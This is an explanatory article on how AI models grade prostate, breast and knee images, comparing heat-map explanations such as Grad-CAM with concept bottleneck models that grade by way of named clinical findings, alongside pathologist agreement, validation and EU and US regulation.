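# Explaining AI grading of medical images in clinical terms

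## What does a pathologist look at when grading a tumour?

When diagnosing cancer, a pathologist, a doctor who examines tissue under the microscope, grades the tumour by judging from its appearance how aggressive it is. The grade is a number on a short scale, which in prostate cancer is the Gleason score. It differs from the stage, which records how far the cancer has spread. *Artificial intelligence in genitourinary pathology* (Patel, Parwani and Satturwar, 2025) lists six commercial software products that detect and grade prostate cancer on digital slides.

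An AI grading model typically returns a grade, sometimes with a heat map laid over the image to show which regions influenced the grade. A pathologist who would have given a different grade learns little from the heat map beyond where to look. An explanation in clinical terms identifies the findings that support the grade. Findings are visual features that clinicians already name and use, such as poorly formed glands or a high count of dividing cells. Judging such an explanation requires knowing how pathologists get from findings to a grade and how often they disagree.

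### From tissue to image

Prostate cancer grading usually begins with a needle biopsy, in which a urologist takes several thin cores of tissue, each around a centimetre long. A laboratory soaks the cores in formalin to stop decay, embeds them in paraffin wax and cuts the wax into slices a few thousandths of a millimetre thick. A technician mounts the slices on glass and stains them, nearly always with haematoxylin and eosin. Haematoxylin turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin turns the rest of the cell and the connective tissue pink. Each slice is a flat cut through three-dimensional tissue, so a healthy gland can look malformed if the blade grazes its edge.

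A scanner then photographs the slide at high magnification and joins the pictures into one file, the whole-slide image. Hietikko, Mirtti and colleagues (2024) scanned their biopsies at 0.26 micrometres per pixel in *Expected impact of MRI-targeted biopsy interreader variability among uropathologists*. At that resolution, a 12-millimetre core is about 46,000 pixels long, and a full slide can contain billions of pixels.

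Researchers also work with tissue microarray cores, small discs of tissue from many tumours mounted together on a single slide. An expert can mark up a whole disc in reasonable time, which is why Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues (2025) built the dataset for *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer* from 1,015 cores. Their images cover roughly 0.7 to 1.9 millimetres of tissue from side to side, much less than a pathologist has available when grading a patient's biopsy.

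### Gleason patterns and the score

The American pathologist Donald Gleason introduced his system in 1966. According to *The current status of renal cell carcinoma and prostate carcinoma grading*, he graded only on architecture, meaning how the cancer cells are arranged, and ignored the appearance of individual cells. A normal prostate gland in cross-section is a ring of cells around a hollow space, the lumen. The further a tumour departs from this structure, the higher its pattern. Gleason's patterns ran from 1 to 5, but later revisions moved the boundaries and pathologists now rarely use 1 and 2, so the lowest pattern in practice is 3.

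In pattern 3 the glands are separate and complete. They vary in size and shape and grow between normal glands, but each has its own lumen, and one could draw a line around each gland.

Pattern 4 covers glands that are still recognisable but defective. van Leenders, van der Kwast and colleagues (2020), in *The 2019 International Society of Urological Pathology (ISUP) Consensus Conference on Grading*, name four forms:

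- poorly formed glands, whose lumen is barely visible or missing
- fused glands, which have run together with no tissue between them
- cribriform glands, sheets of cells pierced by holes like a sieve
- glomeruloid glands, in which a tuft of cells projects into the lumen, so that the gland resembles a filtering unit of the kidney

In pattern 5 the tumour forms few or no glands. The cells lie in solid sheets, in cords or singly. Comedonecrosis, a plug of dead cells in the middle of a nest of tumour, is also graded as pattern 5.

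Any of the four forms counts as pattern 4, but their risks differ. In numerous studies reviewed by van Leenders and colleagues, patients with cribriform glands fared worse than patients with other kinds of pattern 4. The score does not record this difference, and the 2019 conference agreed that pathologists should report invasive cribriform cancer separately.

A tumour often contains more than one pattern, and the Gleason score adds two of them together. On a needle biopsy, the first number is the pattern that takes up the most area. The second is the highest remaining pattern, and a pattern higher than the first counts however little of it there is. If the tumour shows only one pattern, the pathologist counts it twice. Because patterns start at 3, scores run from 6 to 10. In 2014 the International Society of Urological Pathology (ISUP) sorted these scores into five Grade Groups, which most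 reports now give alongside the score.

| Gleason score | Grade Group |
|---|---|
| 3+3=6 | 1 |
| 3+4=7 | 2 |
| 4+3=7 | 3 |
| 4+4=8, 3+5=8 or 5+3=8 | 4 |
| 4+5=9, 5+4=9 or 5+5=10 | 5 |

If 60% of the tumour in a biopsy is pattern 3 and 40% is pattern 4, pattern 3 is written first because it is more common. The score is 3+4=7, and the patient is in Grade Group 2. If the proportions are reversed, the score is 4+3=7 and the patient is in Grade Group 3. The group changes even though the sum is the same, because pattern 4 now makes up most of the tumour. The dividing line between the two groups is at one half, and pathologists usually estimate the proportion by eye.

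Small amounts of pattern 5 have a much larger effect. A biopsy with 60% pattern 3, 37% pattern 4 and 3% pattern 5 scores 3+5=8, which is Grade Group 4. In a prostate that a surgeon has removed whole, the highest pattern must reach 5% of the tumour to enter the score, so van Leenders and colleagues grade the same mixture as 3+4=7, Grade Group 2, with a note about the minor pattern 5.

### What turns on the difference

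The grade matters because some prostate cancers would never trouble the patient, while others spread and kill despite treatment. In *ISUP Grade Group Migration Between Prostate Biopsy and Radical Prostatectomy*, Pasecinic, Novacescu and colleagues (2026) call the biopsy grade the most powerful single predictor of how the disease will turn out.

The distinction between Grade Groups 2 and 3 often affects whether to treat the cancer now or wait. Waiting here means active surveillance, in which doctors monitor the cancer and hold back surgery or radiotherapy unless it shows signs of progressing. NICE, which writes clinical guidance for England, describes this as keeping people within a "window of curability". The European guideline, *EAU-EANM-ESTRO-ESUR-ISUP-SIOG Guidelines on Prostate Cancer-2026 Update. Part I* (Cornford, van den Bergh and colleagues, 2026), recommends surveillance for low-risk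 disease and for selected patients with favourable intermediate-risk cancer in Grade Group 2. For a fit man with a biopsy graded 4+3 (Grade Group 3), doctors more often recommend surgery or radiotherapy, either of which can damage continence and sexual function.

Doctors consider other findings alongside the grade when they decide on treatment. NICE's lowest-risk group requires a Gleason score of 6, an early-stage tumour and a blood level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA, a protein that the prostate makes) below 10 micrograms per litre. For the next group up, NICE lists surveillance as one option beside surgery and radiotherapy, while newer National Health Service guidance recommends surveillance, according to Prostate Cancer UK's *Active surveillance FOI report and policy recommendations*. The amount of pattern 4 also matters within Grade Group 2. In one study that van Leenders and colleagues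 cite, patients whose biopsies had less than 5% pattern 4 in every core did about as well after surgery as patients with 3+3. The 2019 conference agreed that pathologists should state the percentage of pattern 4 on every biopsy that scores 7.

### Breast cancer: a grade that is a sum

Pathologists grade breast cancer differently. In the Nottingham system, which Christopher Elston and Ian Ellis published in 1991, the pathologist scores each of three findings from 1 to 3 and adds the scores. The first is tubule formation, the share of the tumour that still forms hollow tubes. The second is nuclear pleomorphism, or how much the nuclei vary in size and shape. The third is the mitotic count, the number of dividing cells visible in ten high-power microscope fields. The cut-offs for the count depend on the width of the microscope's field; those below are for a field 0.55 millimetres across.

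| Finding | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tubule formation | over 75% of the tumour | 10% to 75% | under 10% |
| Nuclear pleomorphism | small, even nuclei | moderate variation | marked variation |
| Mitotic count | 8 or fewer | 9 to 17 | 18 or more |

A total of 3 to 5 is grade 1, 6 or 7 is grade 2, and 8 or 9 is grade 3. Suppose a tumour forms tubules in 5% of its area (3 points), has moderately varied nuclei (2 points) and shows 12 dividing cells (2 points). The total is 7, so the tumour is grade 2. If it had 18 dividing cells, that feature would score 3 points, bringing the total to 8 and the tumour to grade 3.

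Nottingham and Gleason grades need different kinds of explanation. A Nottingham grade is based on the sum of three scores, so a second reader can dispute one score and recalculate the grade. Gleason findings are instead alternative grounds for assigning a pattern to a patch of tissue, and the grade then depends only on the patterns' area and rank. An explanation of a Gleason grade therefore has to specify which finding is present, where it is, and how much of the tumour it covers.

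### How far pathologists agree

Raw agreement between pathologists is a poor guide, since two people who nearly always give the same grade will agree often without looking. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this when there are several raters. For each biopsy one takes all possible pairs of pathologists and works out the share of pairs that gave the same grade. The average of these shares over all biopsies is $\bar P$. The agreement to expect by chance is $P_e=\sum_j p_j^2$, where $p_j$ is the share of all ratings that went to grade $j$. Then

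$$\kappa=\frac{\bar P-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level, and negative values are worse than chance.

Suppose three pathologists sort ten biopsies into Grade Group 2 or 3. They are unanimous on six and split two to one on four. All three pairs of pathologists agree on a unanimous biopsy, but only one of the three pairs agrees on a split one, so average agreement is $\bar P=(6+4/3)/10=0.73$. If they used the two grades equally often, chance agreement is $P_e=0.5$ and kappa is 0.47. Now suppose that all six unanimous biopsies were Grade Group 2, and that each of the other four got one vote for Grade Group 3. Raw agreement is still 0.73, but chance agreement rises to 0.77 and kappa drops to −0.15. A low kappa for a rare category can therefore partly reflect how seldom the category is used.

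Most medical papers interpret kappa using the Landis and Koch scale, on which values from 0.2 to 0.4 are "fair", 0.4 to 0.6 "moderate", 0.6 to 0.8 "substantial" and above 0.8 "almost perfect".

Hietikko and colleagues had six specialists in urological pathology grade 85 biopsies independently. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.90 on whether a biopsy contained cancer and 0.67 on whether it was benign, Grade Group 1, or a higher grade. The researchers judged this good enough for the screening trial they were preparing, which is reasonable, because the trial mainly needed to separate cancers that matter from those that do not. But neither figure measures agreement on the boundary between Grade Groups 2 and 3.

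The individual grades look much less settled. All six pathologists gave the same Grade Group to 18 of the 85 biopsies, of which 13 were benign and five were cancers. Each pathologist called about a fifth of the biopsies benign, but the share they placed in Grade Group 2 or higher ranged from 45%, for a pathologist with 50 years' experience, to 78%, for one with three. Of 25 biopsies that the original hospital report had put in Grade Group 2, at least four of the six pathologists chose Grade Group 2 for seven and Grade Group 1 for eight. In the clinic they would have consulted colleagues about hard cases, which they did not do here, so everyday grading may be somewhat more consistent.

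Other recent figures for agreement vary with the task. *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI* (Manz, Bäcker and colleagues, 2025) describes agreement on Gleason grades in earlier research as mostly fair to moderate. Mittmann and colleagues had groups of three pathologists annotate images. Kappa within these groups ranged from 0.23 to 1.00 for the Gleason patterns and was often lower for the individual findings. The pathologists could see an existing grade for each image, which probably raised their agreement. *Association Between Biopsy PD-L1 Combined Positive Score and Pathological Upgrading* reports 0.92 on Cohen's kappa, a related measure for two raters. In that study, two experienced specialists examined whole surgical specimens, and the comparison was only between Grade Groups 1 and 2.

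Much of the difficulty is in telling pattern 3 from pattern 4. In the study by Hietikko and colleagues, pathologists disagreed most often about how much of each pattern a biopsy contained. The angle of the cut adds to the difficulty, because small glands without a visible lumen may be true pattern 4 or pattern 3 glands cut at the edge.

A biopsy also samples only a small part of the prostate. In a British registry of 17,598 operations that Pasecinic and colleagues cite, the grade of the removed prostate matched the biopsy grade in 58.9% of cases, was higher in 25.5% and lower in 15.6%. Biopsy grades used to train a model therefore contain errors both from the pathologist's reading and from the biopsy's limited sampling. If the labels come from a single pathologist, the model is likely to learn that person's threshold between patterns 3 and 4.

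### What an image model takes in and puts out

An image classifier takes in three numbers for each pixel, for red, green and blue, and outputs a short list of probabilities. For a piece of prostate tissue, these might be 0.05 for benign, 0.25 for pattern 3, 0.65 for pattern 4 and 0.05 for pattern 5, and the software would then display "pattern 4".

The model condenses the pixels, through many layers of arithmetic, into an embedding, which is a list of perhaps several hundred or a few thousand numbers that represents the image. It then computes the probabilities from that list. During ordinary training, the developers adjust the arithmetic until the probabilities match the grades that pathologists gave. This training does not require any number in the embedding to stand for fused glands or any other finding.

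A whole-slide image is too large for most such models to process at once, so developers cut it into square tiles. Manz and colleagues used tiles of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, each covering 256 micrometres of tissue across, and had their model classify every tile. About 47 of these would fit end to end along a 12-millimetre core. Mittmann and colleagues chose a coarser resolution, at which a patch of 512 by 512 pixels spans about 710 micrometres. Each patch therefore shows more of the tissue's architecture but less detail inside the cells. This resolution suits Gleason patterns but would work badly for counting mitoses, because a nucleus would be only a few pixels wide.

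The simplest way to combine the tile results into one grade is to count the tiles with each pattern. If a model labels 120 tiles as pattern 3 and 80 as pattern 4, the proportions are 60% and 40%, and the ordinary rule gives 3+4=7. A pathologist can retrace this calculation and look at the tiles. But under the biopsy rule, a single tile wrongly labelled pattern 5 would change the result to 3+5=8, so a developer needs to require a minimum number of such tiles before the model includes pattern 5 in the grade.

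The other common approach combines the embeddings before any grade exists. The model assigns each tile $i$ a weight $a_i$, with the weights summing to 1, and adds up the weighted embeddings $h_i$:

$$z=\sum_i a_i h_i$$

It then computes the grade for the whole slide from $z$. Developers like this method because it needs only one label per slide, the grade from the pathology report, and no hand-drawn outlines of tumour areas. The weights show which tiles contributed most to $z$, and software can colour the slide accordingly. They don't show what in those tiles pointed to one grade over another. The usual training data doesn't include this information either. Public collections such as the one from the PANDA challenge, a grading competition with 10,616 slides, mostly come with scores or outlined pattern areas, and Mittmann and colleagues point out that they lack the histological criteria behind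 those labels.

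## What can a clinician check when a model names its findings?

Suppose a model grades a small piece of prostate biopsy as pattern 4, but the pathologist graded it pattern 3. If the software displays only the grade, the pathologist can look at the tissue again and decide whether to change their mind. If it adds a heat map with a cluster of small glands in red, the pathologist knows where to look but still has to guess what about those glands raised the grade. If the software instead outlines eleven of the glands and labels them "poorly formed glands", the pathologist can check that reason by looking for a lumen in each one, and may still disagree with the grade after concluding that these are ordinary pattern 3 glands that the blade only grazed.

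### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

Many heat maps come from Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), which Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues published in 2017. It is a post hoc method, so developers can run it on a trained model without altering it. It works on convolutional networks, image models that pass small filters across the picture. Each filter in a late layer produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter responded at each place. For a patch of 512 by 512 pixels, the grid might be 16 by 16. At the resolution Mittmann and colleagues used, each grid square would span about 44 micrometres of tissue, the width of several nuclei.

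To explain a grade of pattern 4, the software goes through four steps:

1. It runs the image through the model and stores the feature maps $A^1,\dots,A^K$ and the score $y$ for pattern 4, from which the model computes the probability.
2. For each feature map, it calculates how much $y$ would rise if the values in that map rose slightly, and averages the answer over all $Z$ cells of the grid. This gives the map a weight, $\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$.
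3. It multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell and sets negative totals to zero, so that the heat in a cell is $H_{ij}=\max\left(0,\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\right)$.
4. It stretches the grid to the size of the image and colours it.

If three feature maps have weights 0.5, 0.25 and −0.4, a cell where their values are 2, 0 and 0 has a heat of 1.0. A cell with values 0, 4 and 0 also has a heat of 1.0, so both cells get the same shade of red although different filters responded. In a cell with values 1, 0 and 2, the total is −0.3. The software sets this to zero, so the heat map doesn't show the evidence against pattern 4.

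The addition in step 3 discards the information about what the model found. Keeping the terms separate would not recover it, because the filters have no names. One may respond to missing lumens, another to a darker blue in the stain, and many to mixtures that pathologists have no word for.

Even the location a heat map shows is approximate. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, review more than 100 studies for the computational pathology group of MICCAI, an academic society for medical image computing. They warn that Grad-CAM heat maps can highlight background or artefacts, and that the gradients behind them can weaken or distort when a model pools many tiles into one grade for the slide. In radiology, *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* compared seven heat map methods with a benchmark set by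 human experts. Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven located disease significantly worse than the experts. A map can miss the disease because the model responded to something else, so I would not read this result as proof that the maps misrepresent the models.

Some commercial overlays give more information than a Grad-CAM map. Patel and colleagues reproduce three from Ibex's Galen Prostate software. One marks cancer, one colours regions by Gleason grade, and one marks perineural invasion, which is cancer growing around a nerve. The grade overlay shows a pathologist which areas the software counted towards each pattern, but not why it assigned that pattern. The nerve overlay names a finding, but one that isn't used in the Gleason score.

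### Three things to check

An explanation that names and outlines a finding contains three claims, and each can be false while the others are true:

- The finding is there: the outlined glands really are poorly formed.
- The finding supports this grade under the criteria.
- The model relied on the finding when it computed the grade.

A pathologist can check whether the finding is there by looking, if necessary at a neighbouring slice of the same core, where a gland that the blade grazed may show its lumen. But in the dataset that Mittmann and colleagues built, pathologists often agreed less about individual findings than about Gleason patterns, so the model is not necessarily wrong if a pathologist rejects its label. Still, a colleague can give a second opinion on eleven outlined glands much more easily than on an unexplained "pattern 4".

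A clinician can check whether the finding supports the grade using the grading rules, with little need for the image. Poorly formed glands are one of the four forms of pattern 4, so the label fits the grade. If the software had displayed "pattern 4" with the label "solid sheets of cells", the label would contradict the grade, because solid sheets are pattern 5. For the grade of a whole biopsy, area matters as well. If the outlined glands cover a tenth of the tumour and the software marks no other pattern 4, they cannot justify a score of 4+3=7.

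Both checks concern what the software has pointed out, but a model can also miss a finding. For example, the software might score a biopsy 3+4=7 and be right that every gland it outlined is poorly formed. If a few single tumour cells lie elsewhere on the slide, though, the correct score is 3+5=8, Grade Group 4. The pathologist will find that error only by reading the rest of the tissue.

A clinician cannot tell from a model's output whether the model relied on the finding it names. Suppose two models display the same grade, outlines and label. The first model's score depends on the shape of the glands. The second model's developers trained it on slides from two hospitals, one of which treats more advanced cancer and also stains its slides darker. Its score depends mostly on colour, and a separate procedure adds the label afterwards. This example is invented, but Innani and colleagues list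 staining batch, scanner colour, slide background and pen marks among the cues that pathology models can pick up. To tell the two models apart, someone has to intervene, for instance by blurring the glands and checking whether the probability of pattern 4 falls. Such tests have their own difficulties, and a pathologist working through a day's biopsies has no practical way to run them.

Whether the model relied on the finding it named may not matter much for the current patient. Once the pathologist has confirmed that the glands are poorly formed and has read the rest of the slide, the ordinary criteria support the grade, even if the model guessed. Reliance matters for the next patient, whose slide may come from a laboratory with a paler stain. It also matters when the pathologist is undecided and wants to use the model as a second opinion, because a grade based on stain colour is not an assessment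 of the glands.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Researchers call an explanation faithful to the degree that it reflects what determined the model's output, and plausible to the degree that it agrees with what an expert expects to see. A pathologist who compares a model's stated finding with the tissue and the grading criteria is testing plausibility. This check doesn't show whether the model relied on the finding, so it doesn't test faithfulness.

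Innani and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction in less familiar terms. An explanation has "causal validity" if changing the feature it highlights changes the model's prediction. It has "causability", a term they take from the computer scientist Andreas Holzinger and colleagues, if it helps a pathologist reach a clinically meaningful understanding of the output. Experts have to judge causability, for example by rating how well the explanation matches the Gleason or Nottingham criteria. Causability is a little wider than plausibility, since a pathologist may learn nothing from an explanation that matches their expectations.

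An explanation can be plausible but unfaithful, or faithful but implausible. One that points to cribriform glands is plausible for a high-grade cancer. But if the prediction stays the same when someone covers those glands, the explanation is unfaithful, and Innani and colleagues call it misleading. A heat map that highlights the edge of the slide is implausible, but it may be entirely faithful to a badly trained model. Innani and colleagues give such a map zero causability, though it is very useful to a developer looking for faults. Studies in which pathologists score explanations by how sensible they look will therefore favour an explanation that hides a model's flaw over one that exposes it.

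Innani and colleagues argue that explanation research in pathology has mostly stopped at visualisation and should move on to verification. Researchers produce a heat map, see that it covers tumour and conclude that the model works as it should. Verification would require three kinds of evidence. Covering the highlighted region should change the prediction. The model should respond to features that clinicians define, such as cribriform glands or necrosis, and not to patterns nobody can interpret. The explanations should remain valid on slides from other hospitals, scanners and staining protocols. According to the review, few studies test all of these together, and most use test slides from the same institution as the training slides.

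Part of the gap comes from the time the work takes. Some of the more exact methods need hours per slide, which leads researchers to use faster methods such as Grad-CAM. Experts also have to spend time labelling findings, and they disagree with one another. The field has no shared dataset with reference explanations for comparing methods. Innani and colleagues want developers to report at least one gradient-based method, such as Grad-CAM, alongside one that alters the image, and to describe where the results differ.

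Their advice for daily practice is less consistent. In one place they recommend running the slow tests during development and showing clinicians only fast outputs such as Grad-CAM. In another they write that gradient images are too abstract for pathologists, who need to be told which findings, such as cribriform glands or necrosis, make a case high-grade. The two recommendations are compatible only if naming the findings is fast, as it usually is with concept bottleneck models, which predict the findings first and use them to predict the grade.

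### Could validation replace explanation?

Doctors use many tests whose workings they could not describe. They accept these tests because the results are consistent and studies have shown what they mean for patients. Some researchers think doctors should judge AI by the same standard, and that explaining individual decisions adds little or does harm.

The ArteraAI Prostate Test combines digitised biopsy slides with clinical data to identify men with localised prostate cancer who benefit from short-term hormone treatment. In data from a randomised phase III trial, the treatment significantly reduced distant metastasis only in men with a positive test, as Aldea, Salto-Tellez and colleagues report in *ESMO basic requirements for AI-based biomarkers in oncology (EBAI)*. American treatment guidelines now include the test. A list of findings could not have established that benefit, and a pathologist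 could not have checked the list against criteria, because no criteria exist for predicting who will respond.

The critics also think that explanations can mislead. Innani and colleagues report that the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues think current methods often offer false hope when the question is about an individual patient. A clinician can see that an explanation looks right but not whether it is faithful to how the model reached its finding, and may become more confident without being better informed. Babic and colleagues, quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, call this "ersatz understanding".

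Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) present this worry as a dilemma in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper co-authored by Ghassemi. A post hoc explanation uses a second, simpler model to account for the first. If the second model matched the first completely, the first would no longer be a black box and nobody would need the explanation. Otherwise, the second model is unfaithful somewhere, or nobody knows how faithful it is. They would prefer that qualified experts test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, without making claims about its internal workings.

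I think the dilemma proves less than it seems to. A pathologist doesn't need a complete copy of the model to learn whether blurring some glands lowers the probability of pattern 4, which is a narrow claim that a developer can test. Afroogh and colleagues also exclude models that are interpretable by design, so their argument does not apply to a model that really computes its grade from named findings. Ghassemi does see a use for explanations. *Trust and accuracy*, a Schwartz Reisman Institute article about a talk by Ghassemi, recommends them for auditing and monitoring systems to catch flaws and biases.

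The European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) had a panel of 37 experts vote anonymously, in several rounds, on what an AI biomarker (an AI output that guides cancer care) requires. Aldea and colleagues report that the panel considered three things essential: a sound reference standard, good performance, and generalisability, which means performance that holds up in new patients and laboratories. They report that explainability "may not be mandatory".

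The panel recommended that developers run "sanity checks" against shortcut learning, such as removing clinically relevant tissue to see whether performance drops, or adding blur, stain changes and overlaid text to see whether they mislead the model. Innani and colleagues summarise the panel as recommending explainability, but these checks test what the model relies on, and the panel left the part that a clinician would see optional.

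Gleason grading is a harder case for the validation view than the ArteraAI test, because the usual reference standard is other pathologists' grades. Under the ESMO framework, software that measures an established biomarker from the same material a human would use can replace the human reader if its error rate is no higher than the variability between trained readers. Gleason grading software fits that description fairly well. But the specialists in the study by Hietikko and colleagues were rarely unanimous, so the standard would be easy to meet. A model could meet it and still differ from a given pathologist on many biopsies, and the validation study would not show which to believe on any particular biopsy.

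Patel and colleagues cite quadratically weighted kappa values of about 0.86 from the PANDA challenge, using a measure that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. These values indicate strong agreement with experts, but 13% to 14% of cases still involved clinically meaningful disagreement. A pathologist reading a single biopsy wants to know whether it is one of those cases. An outlined finding gives them something to check, but whether this helps clinicians catch more errors has to be tested experimentally.

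Validation is also often missing. Aldea and colleagues note that more than 40% of the AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no clinical validation data in 2024. Patel and colleagues report that prostate models lose accuracy at new institutions and on new scanners.

Innani and colleagues think explainability is not always strictly necessary but contributes strongly to trust, especially in the early years of a technology, in high-stakes decisions and in regulatory review. Trust seems to me the weakest reason they could have chosen, because a plausible but unfaithful explanation also produces trust. A better reason for grading is that pathologists already have written criteria, so when a model names its findings, they can test the grade in each case against established knowledge. This is close to the expert verification that Afroogh and colleagues ask for. The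 argument is much weaker for a model that predicts survival or response to a drug, because pathologists have no rule for deriving the prediction from the finding.

### What regulators require

As of late 2026, neither American nor European device rules specify what explanation a grading model must give. Innani and colleagues write that because the FDA and the European CE marking system don't define sufficient evidence of explainability, developers don't know what to submit and reviewers don't know what to ask for. Patel and colleagues also found no universal regulatory threshold for sensitivity, specificity or agreement with pathologists. All six prostate products in their survey carry the European mark for diagnostic devices, but only one has FDA authorisation, which covers detecting cancer and not grading it.

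Innani and colleagues propose requiring more explanation and testing as risk rises. Heat maps might be enough for software that only pre-screens slides, while high-risk uses would need several explanation methods and tests across hospitals. Regulators don't have to follow this proposal. Innani and colleagues also say that explanations in a regulatory file should support the clinical validation and never replace it.

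The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, comes closer to requiring explanations. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires human oversight, including the ability to disregard or override the output. Neither article prescribes a form of explanation or mentions clinical findings.

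Diagnostic software generally counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act if device law requires an outside body to assess it. Aldea and colleagues expect tools that quantify established biomarkers to fall into class C of the EU's diagnostics regulation, where such assessment is normally required. The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet bind the makers of grading software. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 August 2028 as the date these duties will start to apply to AI in regulated products. CMS, another law firm, lists medical devices among those products.

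The amendment may also reduce the duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) keeps the two device regulations on the list of product laws that apply together with the Act. But where a product law already gives equivalent protection, the European Commission may limit the matching requirement in the Act, provided the level of protection does not fall. It is still unclear whether the Commission will do this for transparency in medical devices.

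The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Aldea and colleagues also cite the ethics committee of the German Medical Association, which holds that AI replacing a physician's judgement requires the patient's explicit consent unless a clinician checks the result for plausibility. A pathologist can start that check with the glands the software outlines, but has to regrade the biopsy if the software gives only a grade.

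## How can a model be built to grade by way of named findings?

A developer can build a concept bottleneck model, which first computes a set of findings and then derives the grade from them alone. For a patch of prostate tissue, the model might output 0.9 for poorly formed glands, 0.2 for cribriform glands and 0.1 for single tumour cells, and then calculate the grade from these three numbers. Innani and colleagues call the model's explanations intrinsic because they are part of its computation, unlike those of a post hoc method such as Grad-CAM.

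In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named these models and compared ways of training them. Researchers had already built similar systems for recognising faces and animals by 2009, but neural networks that went straight from pixels to an answer soon became more accurate. Koh and colleagues wanted to know whether a modern network could work through named concepts without losing accuracy, and their medical example was osteoarthritis of the knee.

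### Grading a knee in two steps

Osteoarthritis wears away the cartilage in a joint. Radiologists grade it on X-rays with the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, which has five grades and combines several visible signs, such as a narrowed joint space and bone spurs. AI researchers often use this scale. The review *Deciphering knee osteoarthritis diagnostic features with explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) counted 28 studies that used it, 18 of which modelled all five grades.

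Koh and colleagues used 36,369 X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of people at risk of the disease. Radiologists had graded the knees and scored ten findings, including joint-space narrowing, bone spurs and calcification. For technical reasons, the researchers merged the two lowest grades, leaving a scale from 0 to 3. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) notes that two knees with the same grade can have different findings. A model therefore cannot work out the findings from the grade.

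The model has two parts. The function $g$ takes the image $x$ and returns ten concept values, $\hat c=g(x)$. The function $f$ takes those values and returns the grade, $\hat y=f(\hat c)$. Koh and colleagues used a standard image network for $g$ and a small three-layer network for $f$. A developer can also convert an existing grading network by shrinking one of its layers to ten numbers and training each number to match one finding.

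During training, the developer adjusts the network to reduce a total error, the loss. For a concept bottleneck model the loss covers both the grade and the findings:

$$L=\sum_i\Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\,y_i\big)+\lambda\sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i),\,c_{ij}\big)\Big]$$

Here $y_i$ is the radiologist's grade for knee $i$, and $c_{ij}$ is the radiologist's score for finding $j$ in that knee. $L_Y$ measures the error in the grade, and $L_{C_j}$ measures the error in the score for finding $j$. The developer chooses the weight $\lambda$, which sets how much the findings count.

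Suppose a knee has a true grade of 2 and the model gives 1.5. With squared errors, the grade loss is 0.25. The model also scores joint-space narrowing as 1 where the radiologist gave 2, and gets the other nine findings right, so the concept loss is 1. If $\lambda$ is 1, the total is 1.25, and most of it comes from the wrong finding. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the total is 0.26, and correcting the narrowing score would lower it by only 0.01. If $\lambda$ is 0, training does not push the ten numbers to match the findings they are named after, and the model is an ordinary black box with one narrow layer. Koh and colleagues chose $\lambda=1$ for the knees.

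### Training the two parts together or apart

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training $g$ and $f$:

- **Independent:** $g$ learns to predict findings from images, while $f$ learns to predict the grade from the radiologists' own findings. The developer connects them only afterwards.
- **Sequential:** $g$ learns first, and $f$ then learns from the findings that $g$ predicts, mistakes included.
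- **Joint:** both parts learn at once from the combined loss, so the concept values can shift if that improves the grade.

The difference matters when $g$ makes systematic mistakes. Suppose $g$ tends to score severe narrowing as 1 instead of 2. Under sequential training, $f$ learns that a predicted 1 often goes with a severe grade, and compensates. Under independent training, $f$ was trained only on the radiologists' scores, so it treats the 1 as correct and the grade comes out too low.

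The training method made little difference on the knees. Sequential and joint training both gave a typical error (root mean square) of 0.418 grades, against 0.435 for independent training. An ordinary network without concepts had an error of 0.441, so grading by way of the ten findings did not reduce accuracy.

### Correcting a finding

A radiologist who disagrees with one of the ten scores can overwrite it, and the software then reruns $f$ on the corrected list and displays the new grade. For example, a simplified $f$ might multiply the narrowing score by 0.8 and the bone-spur score by 0.5, then add the results. A knee that scores 1 for narrowing and 2 for spurs would get a grade of 1.8. If the radiologist sees that the supposed spurs are an artefact and changes the spur score to 0, the grade falls to 0.8.

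Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted findings with the scores that radiologists had recorded, always in the same order. Replacing two of the ten cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. When they replaced all ten, the independently trained model did best, because its $f$ had learned from radiologists' scores. A sequentially trained $f$ still compensates for mistakes that the radiologist has removed.

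When Koh and colleagues replaced the findings of one jointly trained model ($\lambda=0.01$) with the radiologists' scores, its grades became slightly worse. The model's concept values had drifted away from the findings they were named after. The researchers also replaced the three-layer $f$ with a simple weighted sum, which a clinician could read at a glance. The weighted sum was as accurate as the three-layer version before any findings were corrected, but corrections improved it less, and they could not explain why.

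Ma and Gilhuijs (2026), in *Less Annotation, More Interpretation*, ran a similar simulation on models that classify breast lesions and lung nodules as benign or malignant. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that the model scores a random malignant case above a random benign one, where 0.5 is guessing. Correcting the wrong findings raised the AUC from 0.764 to 0.903 for lung nodules, but only from 0.825 to 0.836 for breast masses. The lung result probably overstates the benefit of correction, because radiologists' ratings supplied both the findings and the malignancy label in that dataset. Correcting a finding therefore gives the model the judgement of the radiologists who set the label.

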